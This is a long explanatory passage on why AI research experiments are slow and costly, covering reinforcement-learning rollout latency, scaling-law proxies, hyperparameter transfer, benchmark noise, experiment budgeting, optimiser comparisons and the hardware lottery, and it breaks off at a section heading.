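In ordinary training, the whole text is available from the start, so the model can process all its tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, called rollouts, and needs each token before it can produce the next. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) compares the two for a model with 96 layers and a text of 32,768 tokens. A forward pass in training takes 96 sequential steps, one per layer, while generating the same text takes 3,145,728.

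At 100 tokens per second, that text would take about five and a half minutes to generate. An agent that writes and runs software also has to wait for its programs to finish. If a task takes three hours, its final score isn't available for training until the three hours are over. A run with 200 updates, each based on fresh attempts, would then last at least 600 hours, or 25 days. Dean thought progress stalls in that range. A larger cluster can run thousands of attempts side by side, but each still takes three hours. Testing the finished model on such a task takes just as long.

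The wait is worse when attempts vary in length. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most large systems still work synchronously, collecting a full batch of attempts from one version of the model before updating it. If 99 attempts take one hour each and one takes three, the update has to wait three hours. If each attempt has its own chips, those chips are idle for about two thirds of that time on average.

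Generation also uses the most compute, according to *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026). GRPO is a common method that generates several attempts at the same task and compares their scores. For example, the small-scale experiments in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) took roughly 15 days on a workstation with four GPUs, and GRPO used the most compute because every training step had to generate several answers to each prompt.

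Asynchronous systems reduce the idle time by letting some chips generate attempts while others train, but this makes the training data stale. If the trainer updates the model every ten minutes, an attempt that took three hours comes from a model 18 versions old. That attempt shows what worked for the old model, which may not be what the current one needs to learn.

One remedy is to weight each attempt by how likely the current model is to produce it, relative to the old model. The probability of an attempt is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences build up. If the current model is 1% more likely to produce each token, the ratio for 1,000 tokens is about 21,000, and one attempt could outweigh all the others. Developers can cap the weights, but this makes the correction less accurate. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) proposes a form of capping meant to control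 the resulting bias while keeping training stable.

Other systems try to keep the data fresher. Some load new parameters into the model mid-attempt, so that at least the later tokens come from a recent version. Others pause a long attempt and finish it in a later round. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the staleness that builds up during generation from that which builds up while a finished attempt waits for the trainer. Its method filters the finished attempts and reached its best average accuracy on six benchmarks after 2 hours and 54 minutes of training-step time, sooner than the two methods it was compared with. Filtering can limit how long finished attempts wait, but a three-hour task would not have produced its first score in 2 hours and 54 minutes.

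### Cheaper experiments and faster ones

Using a batch larger than the critical size gives a result sooner but makes the experiment more expensive. A lower rental price reduces the cost without shortening the wait, while faster chips or a smaller model can reduce both.

The 83 GPU-hour run takes about ten hours on eight chips. In Min's simulation, the shortest step for a 1.5-billion-parameter model is about 0.22 seconds, with one sequence of 4,096 tokens on each GPU. At that speed, the 12,600 steps would take about 46 minutes on 390 GPUs and use about 300 GPU-hours. The team would get its answer 13 times sooner but pay about $885 instead of $245.

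In the same ten hours, those 390 GPUs could run 48 ordinary tests in parallel or 13 fast ones in sequence. The sequence is far better for a search like the one for the highest stable learning rate, provided that a program picks each new setting without waiting for a person. Each fast test halves the remaining range, so 13 of them narrow it to 1/8,192 of its original width, while 48 parallel tests narrow it to 1/49. But if the team has 48 unrelated ideas, the fast tests would leave 35 of them untried.

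## Testing ideas on small models

Shrinking the model can shorten an experiment far more than adding chips, which helps only up to a point. Researchers usually cut the parameters and the training text together, and cutting both to a tenth reduces the 83 GPU-hour run to 50 minutes on one chip at the same utilisation. They call the small model a proxy because they want to know how the idea would do at full scale.

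### Fitting a scaling law

The simplest proxy test trains two versions of a model at one small size and keeps the better one. Fitting a scaling law takes runs at several sizes. The simplest form of the law has three unknowns:

Loss = E + K ÷ C^α

C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly. K is how far the loss is above E at one unit of compute, and α sets how fast the loss falls towards E as compute increases.

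With exact measurements, three runs are enough to find E, K and α. Suppose a method reaches losses of 3.000, 2.753 and 2.557 with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, where one unit is the compute used in a small test. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.247 and the second by 0.196, which is 0.794 times as much. Since 10^−0.10 is 0.794, α is 0.10. If every further drop is 0.794 times the one before, the drops add up to 0.247 ÷ (1 − 0.794), or 1.2. So K is 1.2, and E is 3.0 − 1.2, or 1.8. At 10,000 units, the formula predicts a loss of 2.278. The three runs use 111 units in total, about 1% of the compute for the 10,000-unit run.

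Real measurements contain errors, and extrapolation magnifies them. If the middle loss is measured 0.01 too high, the same arithmetic gives a floor of about 1.2 instead of 1.8, and a predicted loss of 2.22. If it is measured 0.01 too low, the estimated floor is about 2.1 and the predicted loss is 2.32.

With more runs and a consistent recipe, forecasts can be far more accurate than that. Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, published a forecast of the final loss before training a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 300 times less compute than the run.

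A scaling law describes the best loss a method can reach at each model size, so researchers first have to find good hyperparameters, the settings they choose, such as the learning rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that this search matters more than any other part of the procedure. They fitted laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked them on larger models of up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 random combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they could not find a usable law. A law was visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256.

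Tuning a small model takes more tries because fewer combinations of settings work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher would need about 37 random tries at the smaller size, and 10 at the larger, for a 95% chance of hitting at least one such combination. The extra tries take little compute because the runs are so small. Trying 256 combinations at each of four sizes (4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters) takes about a third of the compute of a single 1-billion-parameter run.

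Mistakes in small runs can lead to very expensive mistakes in large ones. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, who did much to establish scaling laws for language models, concluded that developers with more compute should increase parameters much faster than training text. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. In the meantime, developers had trained several large models on too little text. Lourie and colleagues cite later work that traced the disagreement to details that matter most in small models, including how researchers counted parameters and whether they tuned settings separately for each model size. In Lourie and colleagues' own experiments, the method of counting parameters made little difference.

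### Carrying settings from a small model to a large one

A method that outperforms the alternatives on small models still needs new settings on a large one. The best learning rate usually changes with width, the number of units in each layer. Each unit in a hidden layer adds up inputs from the whole layer below. With Adam, the most common family of optimisers, each weight changes by roughly the learning rate at every step, and many of these changes push the sum in the same direction. Doubling the width therefore roughly doubles the change in the sum, so a learning rate that suited the small model can make the large one unstable.

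Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, corrects for this. As *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains, it scales both the random starting weights and the learning rate with width, so that the size of each update relative to the weights stays about the same. For hidden layers, the rule for the learning rate is:

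Large model's rate = small model's rate × small width ÷ large width

If a learning rate of 0.004 works best for a model with a width of 512, a model with a width of 4,096 should use 0.0005. The wider model has about 64 times as many parameters in its layers, so trying 20 rates on the small model takes less than a third of the compute needed to train the large model once on the same text.

The rule has some theoretical support. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) shows that under μP's scaling, the best learning rate approaches a constant as width grows, but the proof covers only linear networks, which are much simpler than transformers. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) notes that the theory assumes a very wide network and a limited number of steps, while real runs take many steps relative to the network's width.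 Its experiments also link some training instabilities to a learning rate that is too low in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers.

The rule works better for changes in width than for other changes. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends it to deeper models and larger batches. In its experiments, the best learning rate carried over to longer training runs that used bigger batches for the same number of steps, but not to runs that added steps at the same batch size. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent research showing that the rule's benefit appears mainly early in training unless developers also adjust weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling the weights towards zero.

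A new architecture may also need a new rule. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that the best learning rate did not carry over for nGPT, a transformer variant, until the researchers changed how its settings scale. Lourie and colleagues suggest that many different rules still work reasonably well because large models are less sensitive to their settings, so a slightly wrong learning rate does little harm.

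### Stopping weak candidates early

Researchers can also save compute by not finishing every run. Successive halving is a simple way to do this:

1. Start all the candidates and train each for a short first stage.
2. Rank them by loss and stop the worse half.
3. Continue the others until each has had twice as much training in total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one candidate is left, then finish its run.

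With 16 candidates and a first stage of one sixteenth of a full run, the compute adds up as follows:

| Round | Candidates | Training completed by the end of the round | Compute used, in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 1/8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | All | 0.5 |

The total is 3 full runs instead of 16, or about 250 GPU-hours instead of 1,330 at 83 GPU-hours per run. On one eight-chip server, the search takes about 31 hours instead of 166. A team with enough chips to run all 16 at once doesn't get its answer any sooner, because the last candidate still has to finish, but it can use the freed chips for other tests.

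The method favours candidates that start fast. A run with a high learning rate often looks worse than the others until the rate comes down near the end, and by then the team has stopped it. Making the first cut later lowers this risk but uses more compute. If the team trains all 16 candidates to a quarter of the run, takes eight to the halfway point and finishes four, it uses the compute of 8 full runs, which is still half of what finishing all 16 would take.

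Small differences between partly trained models are unreliable too, because scores fluctuate between checkpoints (saved copies of the model). *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that, at almost any point in training, a moving average of recent scores predicted the models' final ranking better than the latest score did.

### How often small runs pick the right data

A researcher who changes the architecture can usually judge the result by loss alone. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same text have about the same abilities if they reach the same loss, even when their architectures differ. This no longer holds if the text changes, so researchers comparing training data rely more on benchmarks, which are noisier than loss.

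*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how often small runs lead to the right choice of data by training large and small models on the same 25 collections of text. The team, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, used well-known web collections along with filtered and mixed versions of them. It trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 100 tokens per parameter. With three seeds for each combination of size and collection, that made 1,050 models, although the team stopped the second and third runs at the smaller sizes a quarter of the way through. The experiments took about 820,000 H100 hours, which would cost $2.4 million at $2.95 an hour, more than most teams could afford to spend on checking their proxies.

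The 25 collections make 300 pairs. The right choice in each pair was the collection whose 1-billion-parameter models scored higher on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, averaged over three seeds. Ranking the collections with 150-million-parameter models gave the right choice about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and used roughly 2% of the compute of the large run. Eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several sizes did no better than ranking at one size with the same compute. A partly trained larger model predicted the winner about as well as a fully trained smaller model that had used equal compute.

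At 80% accuracy, about 60 of the 300 choices are still wrong. Many of these are probably between options that perform similarly, so the wrong choice does little harm. Accuracy also depends heavily on the benchmark. Rankings on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, were predictable with 100,000 times less compute than the target run. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, almost nothing short of the target run gave a useful prediction.

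DataDecide used the same training settings for every collection at a given model size, which researchers generally consider fair. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this can lead developers to choose the wrong collection, because they tune the final model's settings to the data they have chosen. The team trained a 125-million-parameter model on a popular web collection and on a version with more of the duplicates removed. The original was better at one common learning rate, but the version with fewer duplicates was better at a slightly higher one.

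Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with the effect of a single training step. With a learning rate of η, the step changes the loss by approximately:

Change in loss ≈ −η × alignment + ½ × η² × curvature

Alignment measures how well the update direction from the training data also lowers the loss on the test text. Curvature measures how quickly that benefit runs out as the step gets longer. Suppose one collection of training data has an alignment of 1.0 and a curvature of 20, and another has 0.9 and 10. The first is better at learning rates below 0.02, but above that the second is better.

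To fix this, the team trains the proxies with a learning rate so small that curvature hardly matters. They tested 23 data recipes on the 125-million-parameter model and compared the ranking with that of 1-billion-parameter models tuned separately for each recipe. With a learning rate 30 times lower than usual, the small models were poor, but the rank correlation exceeded 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order. The largest models tested had only 1 billion parameters, so the result does not show that the order would hold for models hundreds of times larger.

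### Telling a real gain from noise

Even with a perfect proxy, a team will sometimes pick the wrong method when the difference between methods is smaller than the noise. In DataDecide, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their seeds had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points for some data collections. With that much noise, if a new method is really 1 point better and a team runs each method once, the new method will score higher only about 64% of the time.

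Repeating the runs helps, but the number needed grows with the square of the noise. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level, the standard rule is approximately:

Runs per method = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ gain)²

With a standard deviation of 2 points, confirming a 4-point gain takes 4 runs per method, and confirming a 1-point gain takes 64. At 83 GPU-hours each, the 128 runs for the 1-point gain would cost about $31,000. If the standard deviation were 0.5 points, 4 runs per method would be enough to confirm that gain. Many researchers can afford only three seeds, so they can detect a large improvement but will miss most small ones.

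Choosing a better measure can take much less compute than repeating runs. Heineman and colleagues, also at Ai2, compared the signal and noise of 30 benchmarks. They defined signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score, and noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average. On ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, the scores of a 1-billion-parameter model's last 30 checkpoints spanned 1.7 percentage points.

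The ratio of signal to noise was a good guide to whether a benchmark's small-scale rankings would hold at 1 billion parameters, accounting for about 63% of the differences between benchmarks. Signal alone and noise alone were both poor guides. Noise from the order of the data and from the random starting values closely tracked noise between checkpoints, so a researcher can estimate how noisy a benchmark is from a single run, without training more models on extra seeds.

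More questions did not always make a benchmark more reliable. For MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, decisions based on the 16 subjects with the best ratios were 2.6 percentage points more accurate than decisions based on the full test. Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints raised the accuracy of decisions based on all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%.

The largest gains came from scoring models by the probability they give to the correct answer instead of marking their answers right or wrong. Two small models may both fail every problem on a coding test, but one may still give the correct programs a higher probability. With this measure, called bits per byte, 150-million-parameter models ranked data correctly 95.7% of the time on a set of programming problems, up from 74.3%. On a set of school mathematics problems, they ranked data correctly 76.7% of the time, up from 46.0%, which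 is about the level of guessing.

The mathematics result is of limited use because Heineman and colleagues scored both the small and the large models in bits per byte, which reflects the probability a model assigns to the right solution. When Magnusson and colleagues used a similar measure for the small models but judged the large ones by correct answers, predictions for mathematics stayed close to guessing, although those for programming improved to about 80% accuracy. Small models may be able to show which data will make the right solution more probable, but not which will lead to more solved problems.

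Newer measures are meant to close that gap. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), the researchers gave small models solutions written by an expert and measured how often the next token was among the model's five most likely guesses. When comparing two DataDecide collections, this measure picked the better one more than 85% of the time, with about one hundred-thousandth of the target run's compute. Ordinary benchmark scores needed about 10,000 times more compute to match that accuracy. The researchers think the measure works because a small model that cannot solve a problem can still follow someone else's solution.

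Researchers disagree about how predictable benchmark scores are. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. But Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that a simple power law can predict the logarithm of accuracy from the training budget, as long as the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed.

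### When the better method loses the small test

Repeats and better measures cannot help if the ranking really does change with scale. Take the method from the scaling-law example, call it A, and compare it with a method B that starts out worse but improves faster:

A = 1.8 + 1.2 × C^−0.10

B = 1.8 + 1.35 × C^−0.12

| Compute (small tests) | Loss of A | Loss of B | B's loss minus A's |
|---|---|---|---|
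| 0.1 | 3.311 | 3.580 | +0.269 |
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.150 | +0.150 |
| 10 | 2.753 | 2.824 | +0.071 |
| 100 | 2.557 | 2.577 | +0.020 |
| 1,000 | 2.401 | 2.389 | −0.012 |
| 10,000 | 2.278 | 2.247 | −0.031 |

The curves cross where C^0.02 equals 1.35 ÷ 1.2, or 1.125, which gives a C of about 360. Below that, A has the lower loss in every comparison, and running more seeds only makes the team more confident in the wrong method. If the small test is the 83 GPU-hour run, each method would need a run of about 30,000 GPU-hours, costing some $88,000, to reach the crossing point. At 10,000 units, A would need nearly twice the compute to match B's loss.

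The small tests do show B catching up, since it trails by 0.269 at a tenth of a unit but by only 0.150 at one unit. Testing every idea at both sizes takes only 10% more compute than testing at the larger size alone. But the narrowing gap doesn't reliably show whether the curves will cross, or where. In the earlier fit, an error of 0.01 in one measurement moved the prediction at 10,000 units by about 0.05, more than B's whole advantage there.

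Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested where to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals. The original design put them after each main block of calculation (post-norm), while most later models put them before it (pre-norm). Researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm, partly because its advantage is greatest in deep models, which take a lot of compute to test. Lourie and colleagues compared the two at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as a handful of 1-billion-parameter runs.

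Pre-norm did better than post-norm at the sizes the team tested and was easier to tune. The extrapolation to larger sizes was less clear. If the two designs share a loss floor, pre-norm stays ahead, but if each has its own, the fitted curves put post-norm ahead at some larger size. The team chose pre-norm because it trusted the comparison more near the measured sizes, and because a design is of little use if nobody can find good settings for it.

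### Problems that appear only at scale

The Chinese developer MiniMax had a more serious surprise with attention, the part of a transformer that compares each token with earlier ones. Full attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Other kinds need less computation because they limit or approximate these comparisons. *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (MiniMax, 2025) describes small models that mixed one of these kinds with full attention and did as well as models with only full attention on the benchmarks then in use.

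At a larger scale, the mixed design was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The team built a small-scale test for this weakness and improved the design until it seemed to match full attention again. But the team did not know whether the new test would still predict performance at an even larger scale, or what other weaknesses it had missed. It kept full attention for its M2 model.

A later ablation found a weakness that appeared only with long texts. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* compares full attention with a mixed design using sliding windows, which compare each token only with nearby ones. Both scored 99 on two tasks with texts of 32,000 tokens, but on a task with 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 and the mixed design 72. MiniMax is still pursuing attention that needs less compute, and VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*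 describes a successor that uses a new kind.

Training can also go wrong at scale in ways that small runs don't reveal. MiniMax had serious trouble with numerical precision during reinforcement learning for its earlier M1 model, and says that optimisation problems often appear only at scale. It also warns that results can go out of date, because the best architecture depends on the data and the optimiser. An experiment on last month's data mix might give the opposite result today.

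### Testing at a ladder of sizes

Developers therefore test ideas on models of increasing size. Google's researchers include a medium scale between the smallest and largest models, Dean told Patel. The later tests also show whether changes interfere with each other. Dean gave the example of a better way to feed in video, which might interact with a seemingly unrelated change to how training updates the parameters.

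A ladder keeps total compute low because few ideas reach the largest sizes. Suppose a team tests 1,000 ideas at 1 unit of compute each, the best 50 at 10 units each and the best 5 at 100 units each. The three stages use 1,000, 500 and 500 units, or 2,000 in all, while testing every idea at 100 units would use 100,000. But if the team promotes only the ideas that are ahead at each stage, it drops method B at the first. To keep B, it would have to promote some ideas that are behind but catching up, which leaves fewer places for the current leaders.

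Lourie and colleagues recommend a few widely spaced model sizes over many similar ones. In their own test, they fit the curve to two sizes and kept a third to check it. The check is essential because, as *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues, proxy experiments alone cannot establish that their results carry over to larger models. Someone therefore has to run at least some of the larger experiments.

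## Which ideas are dropped when tests are expensive

Even with small models, a team that can afford only a few tests has to leave most of its ideas untried. It will try to keep the best ones, but the cost of testing also affects which ideas it keeps, in ways that have little to do with their quality.

### Why a small budget favours safe ideas

If every test has the same chance p of success, and the results are independent, then for n tests:

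Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each idea has a 2% chance of working, testing 50 ideas gives a 64% chance of at least one success, but testing 5 gives only 10%. With safer ideas that work 30% of the time, 5 tests give an 83% chance. A doctoral student with only 5 tests who needs a result to publish will therefore tend to pick safe ideas, even if the riskier ones are worth more on average.

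Suppose a long shot has a 2% chance of success, a safe idea has a 30% chance, and a successful long shot is worth 30 times as much as a successful safe idea. Testing a long shot then has an expected value of 0.02 × 30, or 0.6, twice the 0.3 for a safe idea.

| Plan | Chance of at least one success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 safe ideas | 83% | 1.5 |
| 4 safe ideas, 1 long shot | 76% | 1.8 |
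| 5 long shots | 10% | 3.0 |
| 50 long shots | 64% | 30 |
| 5 safe ideas, 45 long shots | 93% | 28.5 |

A team with 50 tests can use five of them on safe ideas, which makes it very likely to have something to show, and still get 95% of the highest possible expected value. The student with five tests gives up half the expected value to be reasonably sure of a result.

If ten such students, with 50 tests between them, all tried different long shots, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded, and their combined work would have twice the expected value of ten safe projects. But about nine of the ten students would finish with nothing. A funder who cared only about the total value would prefer the long shots, but would have to persuade the students that failure would not end their careers.

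Success rates for AI research ideas are mostly guesswork. For changes to websites and other online products, *Towards Continuous Compounding Effects and Agile Practices in Educational Experimentation* (2021) reports that about 70% of promising ideas failed to improve their target measure, rising to 80% to 90% in systems that were already well optimised. At those higher failure rates, even five fairly safe ideas would give only a 41% to 67% chance of at least one success. The paper also reports no strong link between how much effort an idea took to code and how valuable it was, which is a reason to try easy ideas that nobody rates highly, as long as testing them takes few resources.

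A team that can run few tests also seldom retries a failed idea, even though each test measures only one program written for that idea. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) studied this in automated research systems and found that, in a typical case, twelve programs written to the same specification answered between 138 and 140 of 160 test questions correctly. A difference this small matters only when two ideas perform almost equally well, but a bug can have a larger effect. If an unlikely idea had a 2% chance of success per test, and half of all first attempts contained a bug that hid the gain, that chance would fall to 1%. Five tests of such ideas would then have only about a 5% chance of finding anything.

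### Many small tests or a few large ones

A team can also run more tests on the same budget by making each one smaller. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) works out when this is worthwhile for companies that run A/B tests, which compare results from random groups of users shown different versions of a product.

In the model, a company has a list of ideas and a fixed number of users to test them on. Each idea has a true quality, which may be negative. The company knows how quality varies across ideas, but not the quality of any one idea. A test with n users measures an idea's quality with a random error whose standard deviation is σ ÷ √n, where σ is the variation between users. The company combines this measurement with what it knows about ideas in general, and adopts the idea if its expected quality is above zero.

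The best way to divide users among tests depends on how rare very good ideas are. Suppose the chance that an idea is better than x falls in proportion to x^−α. If α is 3, ideas at least twice as good are one eighth as common. If α is 1.3, the distribution has a much fatter tail, and they are about two fifths as common. Azevedo and colleagues show that when the average idea is harmful and α is below 3, the company should test every idea, even if the tests are small. If α is above 3, a company with few users should test only some of its ideas and give each a large sample.

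An early version of the paper, *A/B Testing* (2018), gives a rough derivation. A company running small tests might adopt only ideas that score at least five standard errors above average. It would then catch nearly every idea whose true quality is more than seven standard errors above average. Adding up the value of those ideas gives:

Value of one test ∝ ∫ x · x^−(α+1) dx, from x = 7σ ÷ √n upwards

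The value of a test on n users is proportional to n^((α−1)/2), where a lower α means fatter tails. If α is 3, the exponent is 1, so two half-size tests are worth the same as one full-size test. If α is 1.3, a half-size test keeps 90% of the value, so two are worth 1.8 times as much as one full-size test. If α is 5, a half-size test keeps only a quarter of the value, so splitting the users between two ideas halves the total. A rough test is good enough to find a huge success, but it misses the modest gains that make up most of the value when tails are thin.

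The 2018 version applied the model to 1,466 tests on Microsoft's search engine Bing, with an average of about 19 million users each. Azevedo and colleagues estimated an α of 1.15 for the main measure, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. Their later overview, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), uses 1.31 and cites evidence of fat tails at Facebook and eBay too. The marketing blog post *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes a later version of the paper, in which the best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's gains. Testing 20% more ideas with the same number of users would have raised the gains by about 17%.

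However, α was about 4 for two measures of long-run Bing use, so large tests are better under the same model. Azevedo and colleagues also warn against applying the Bing result to other settings, even newer products at the same company.

Small tests can also be worthwhile when idea quality doesn't have fat tails. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) studied tests at Netflix and assumed that idea quality follows a normal distribution, whose tails are thinner than any power law's. They still found that Netflix should run many more and smaller tests, if running a test costs nothing. In their model, tests have a best size, and a company with plenty of users should run as many tests of that size as it can. But if it has too few users for even one, it should put them all into a single test. A university group with very little compute may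 be in that position.

The people running tests may also want larger ones than would be best for the company. Sudijono and colleagues point out that a larger test is easier to pass, although they think this incentive is weak. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) observes that research on A/B testing has largely ignored such conflicts between an organisation and the people who propose and run its experiments.

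### Whether AI ideas have fat tails

Estimating α for AI research would require a laboratory's full record of tests, including the failures, and laboratories rarely publish such records. A few ideas, such as the transformer, have clearly mattered far more than most, but a list of famous successes leaves out the ordinary ideas and so would fit many distributions. The tail may also differ between kinds of ideas. Changes to the optimiser, for example, seem to produce modest gains when researchers test them carefully.

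Some of the model's assumptions also fail for AI experiments. A Bing test with fewer users measures the same thing less precisely, but ideas may rank differently on a small model than on a large one. Running fewer seeds is the closest equivalent to testing on fewer users. If the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, the 64 runs needed to confirm a 1-point gain could instead test 64 ideas once each, which would probably reveal any 8-point gain. One or two useless ideas would also look good by chance, but a few repeat runs would identify them.

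The case for many small tests is therefore stronger when "small" means fewer repeats than when it means a smaller model. It also rests on the assumptions that ideas take no human time and that their gains add up. But 64 ideas at 8 hours of human work each would take 512 hours, and in Shazeer's experience, promising changes fail to combine about half the time.

### Unequal tuning

A new method usually has to beat one that researchers have been adjusting for years. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes how, once a type of model becomes popular, more researchers work on it and find settings that improve its results, which people then take as proof that the original idea was better.

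A new method needs its own tuning, which can cost far more than a single test. If tuning takes about ten random tries, as it did for Lourie and colleagues' 134-million-parameter models, it would cost about $2,450 for the 1-billion-parameter model and about $245,000 for the model ten times larger. A team that can't pay for this may reuse the baseline's settings and reject the new method because it does badly with them.

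Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the Lion optimiser worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW, even though the two are similar. Anyone who tested Lion with AdamW's value would have underrated it.

In published papers, the bias often favours the new method, because its inventors tune it carefully but take the baseline's settings from earlier work. Several papers that claimed large gains over AdamW ran it with settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters, a gain as large as many of those claimed for new optimisers.

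To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimisers, including AdamW, by changing one setting at a time until no change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of text, then used the results to predict good settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Inventors of new optimisers had typically claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. With fair tuning, none exceeded 1.4 times, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for the largest model when it trained on eight times the standard amount of text. These speed-ups are measured by the number of tokens needed for training. The best new optimisers also take up to 10% longer per step if developers program them well, which could cancel nearly all of a 1.1-fold gain.

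The ranking of the optimisers also depended on the test. Muon was best with smaller amounts of text, but Soap and Kron overtook it with eight times the standard amount. Some optimisers changed places several times during a single run as the learning rate fell, so a team that stopped its tests early could have picked the wrong one.

Wen and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons that reached similar conclusions. In 2021, Schmidt and colleagues found that unequal tuning could explain most of the speed-ups claimed at the time, and that the best optimiser varied from problem to problem. In 2023, Kaddour and colleagues found that AdamW remained competitive on older kinds of language model once it was properly tuned.

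Inflated claims can hurt good ideas as well. A developer who has seen many claimed twofold gains disappear has reason to ignore the next one, even if it is real, because checking it means repeating the tuning. Most developers stayed with AdamW for years. When Wen and colleagues wrote, the main exception was the developer of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model trained with a version of Muon.

Even careful comparisons can disagree. Semenov and colleagues, working at the same time as Wen and colleagues, found that the optimisers Mars and AdEMAMix did better than Muon. Wen and colleagues think the disagreement is mainly due to batch size. Mars and AdEMAMix reduce noise in the gradient, which helps most with small batches. Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned runs used batches of 20,000 or 100,000 tokens, apparently on one to eight H100s. Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000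 tokens on 128 TPU chips, equivalent to about 12 H100s, because smaller batches would have left the chips partly idle. Each team may therefore have found the best optimiser for its own hardware.

### Ideas that do not suit the chips

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that this has happened throughout the history of AI. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

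Hooker's main example is neural networks. By 1989 researchers had most of the methods they needed, but ordinary processors were slow at the large matrix multiplications these networks depend on. The popular programming languages LISP and Prolog suited symbolic AI, in which people write down knowledge as logical rules. Graphics cards (GPUs), developed for games and film, later made deep networks practical. She cites a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

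Suppose a new architecture needs only half the arithmetic of the standard one but runs at 5% utilisation instead of 40%. By the second formula for training time, it takes four times as long to train. The 83 GPU-hour run becomes about 333 GPU-hours and costs about $980 instead of $245, so a team can test the new architecture only a quarter as often on the same budget.

Capsule networks, for example, were designed to handle rotated objects and the arrangement of parts better than ordinary image classifiers do. Hooker cites Barham and Isard, who reported in 2019 that capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, because some of their operations don't fit the matrix multiplications those chips do best. That makes capsule networks expensive to test, but it doesn't show that they would have beaten ordinary classifiers on better-suited hardware.

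Sparse models faced a similar problem but had better prospects. Removing individual parameters that a trained network doesn't need can greatly reduce its arithmetic, but a chip built to multiply whole tables of numbers still spends time on the zeros left behind. When Hooker wrote, the first chips with support for sparsity were already on sale, and she expected more. Developing a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years, so chip makers needed a use that would last more than three years. They could expect lasting demand for chips that made popular models cheaper to run, but an unproven architecture had no customers.

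*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) suggests that researchers should design methods for hardware still in development, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build it. This may work when a suitable chip is in development, but otherwise a team has to get its first results on chips that don't suit the idea.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes the same risk for text diffusion, which produces text by repeatedly refining a whole passage. Developers may neglect it because current hardware favours transformers that generate one token at a time. The paper also notes that concentrating on methods that already run well can speed up progress, as happened when deep learning moved to GPUs.

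### Whether the winners were simply better

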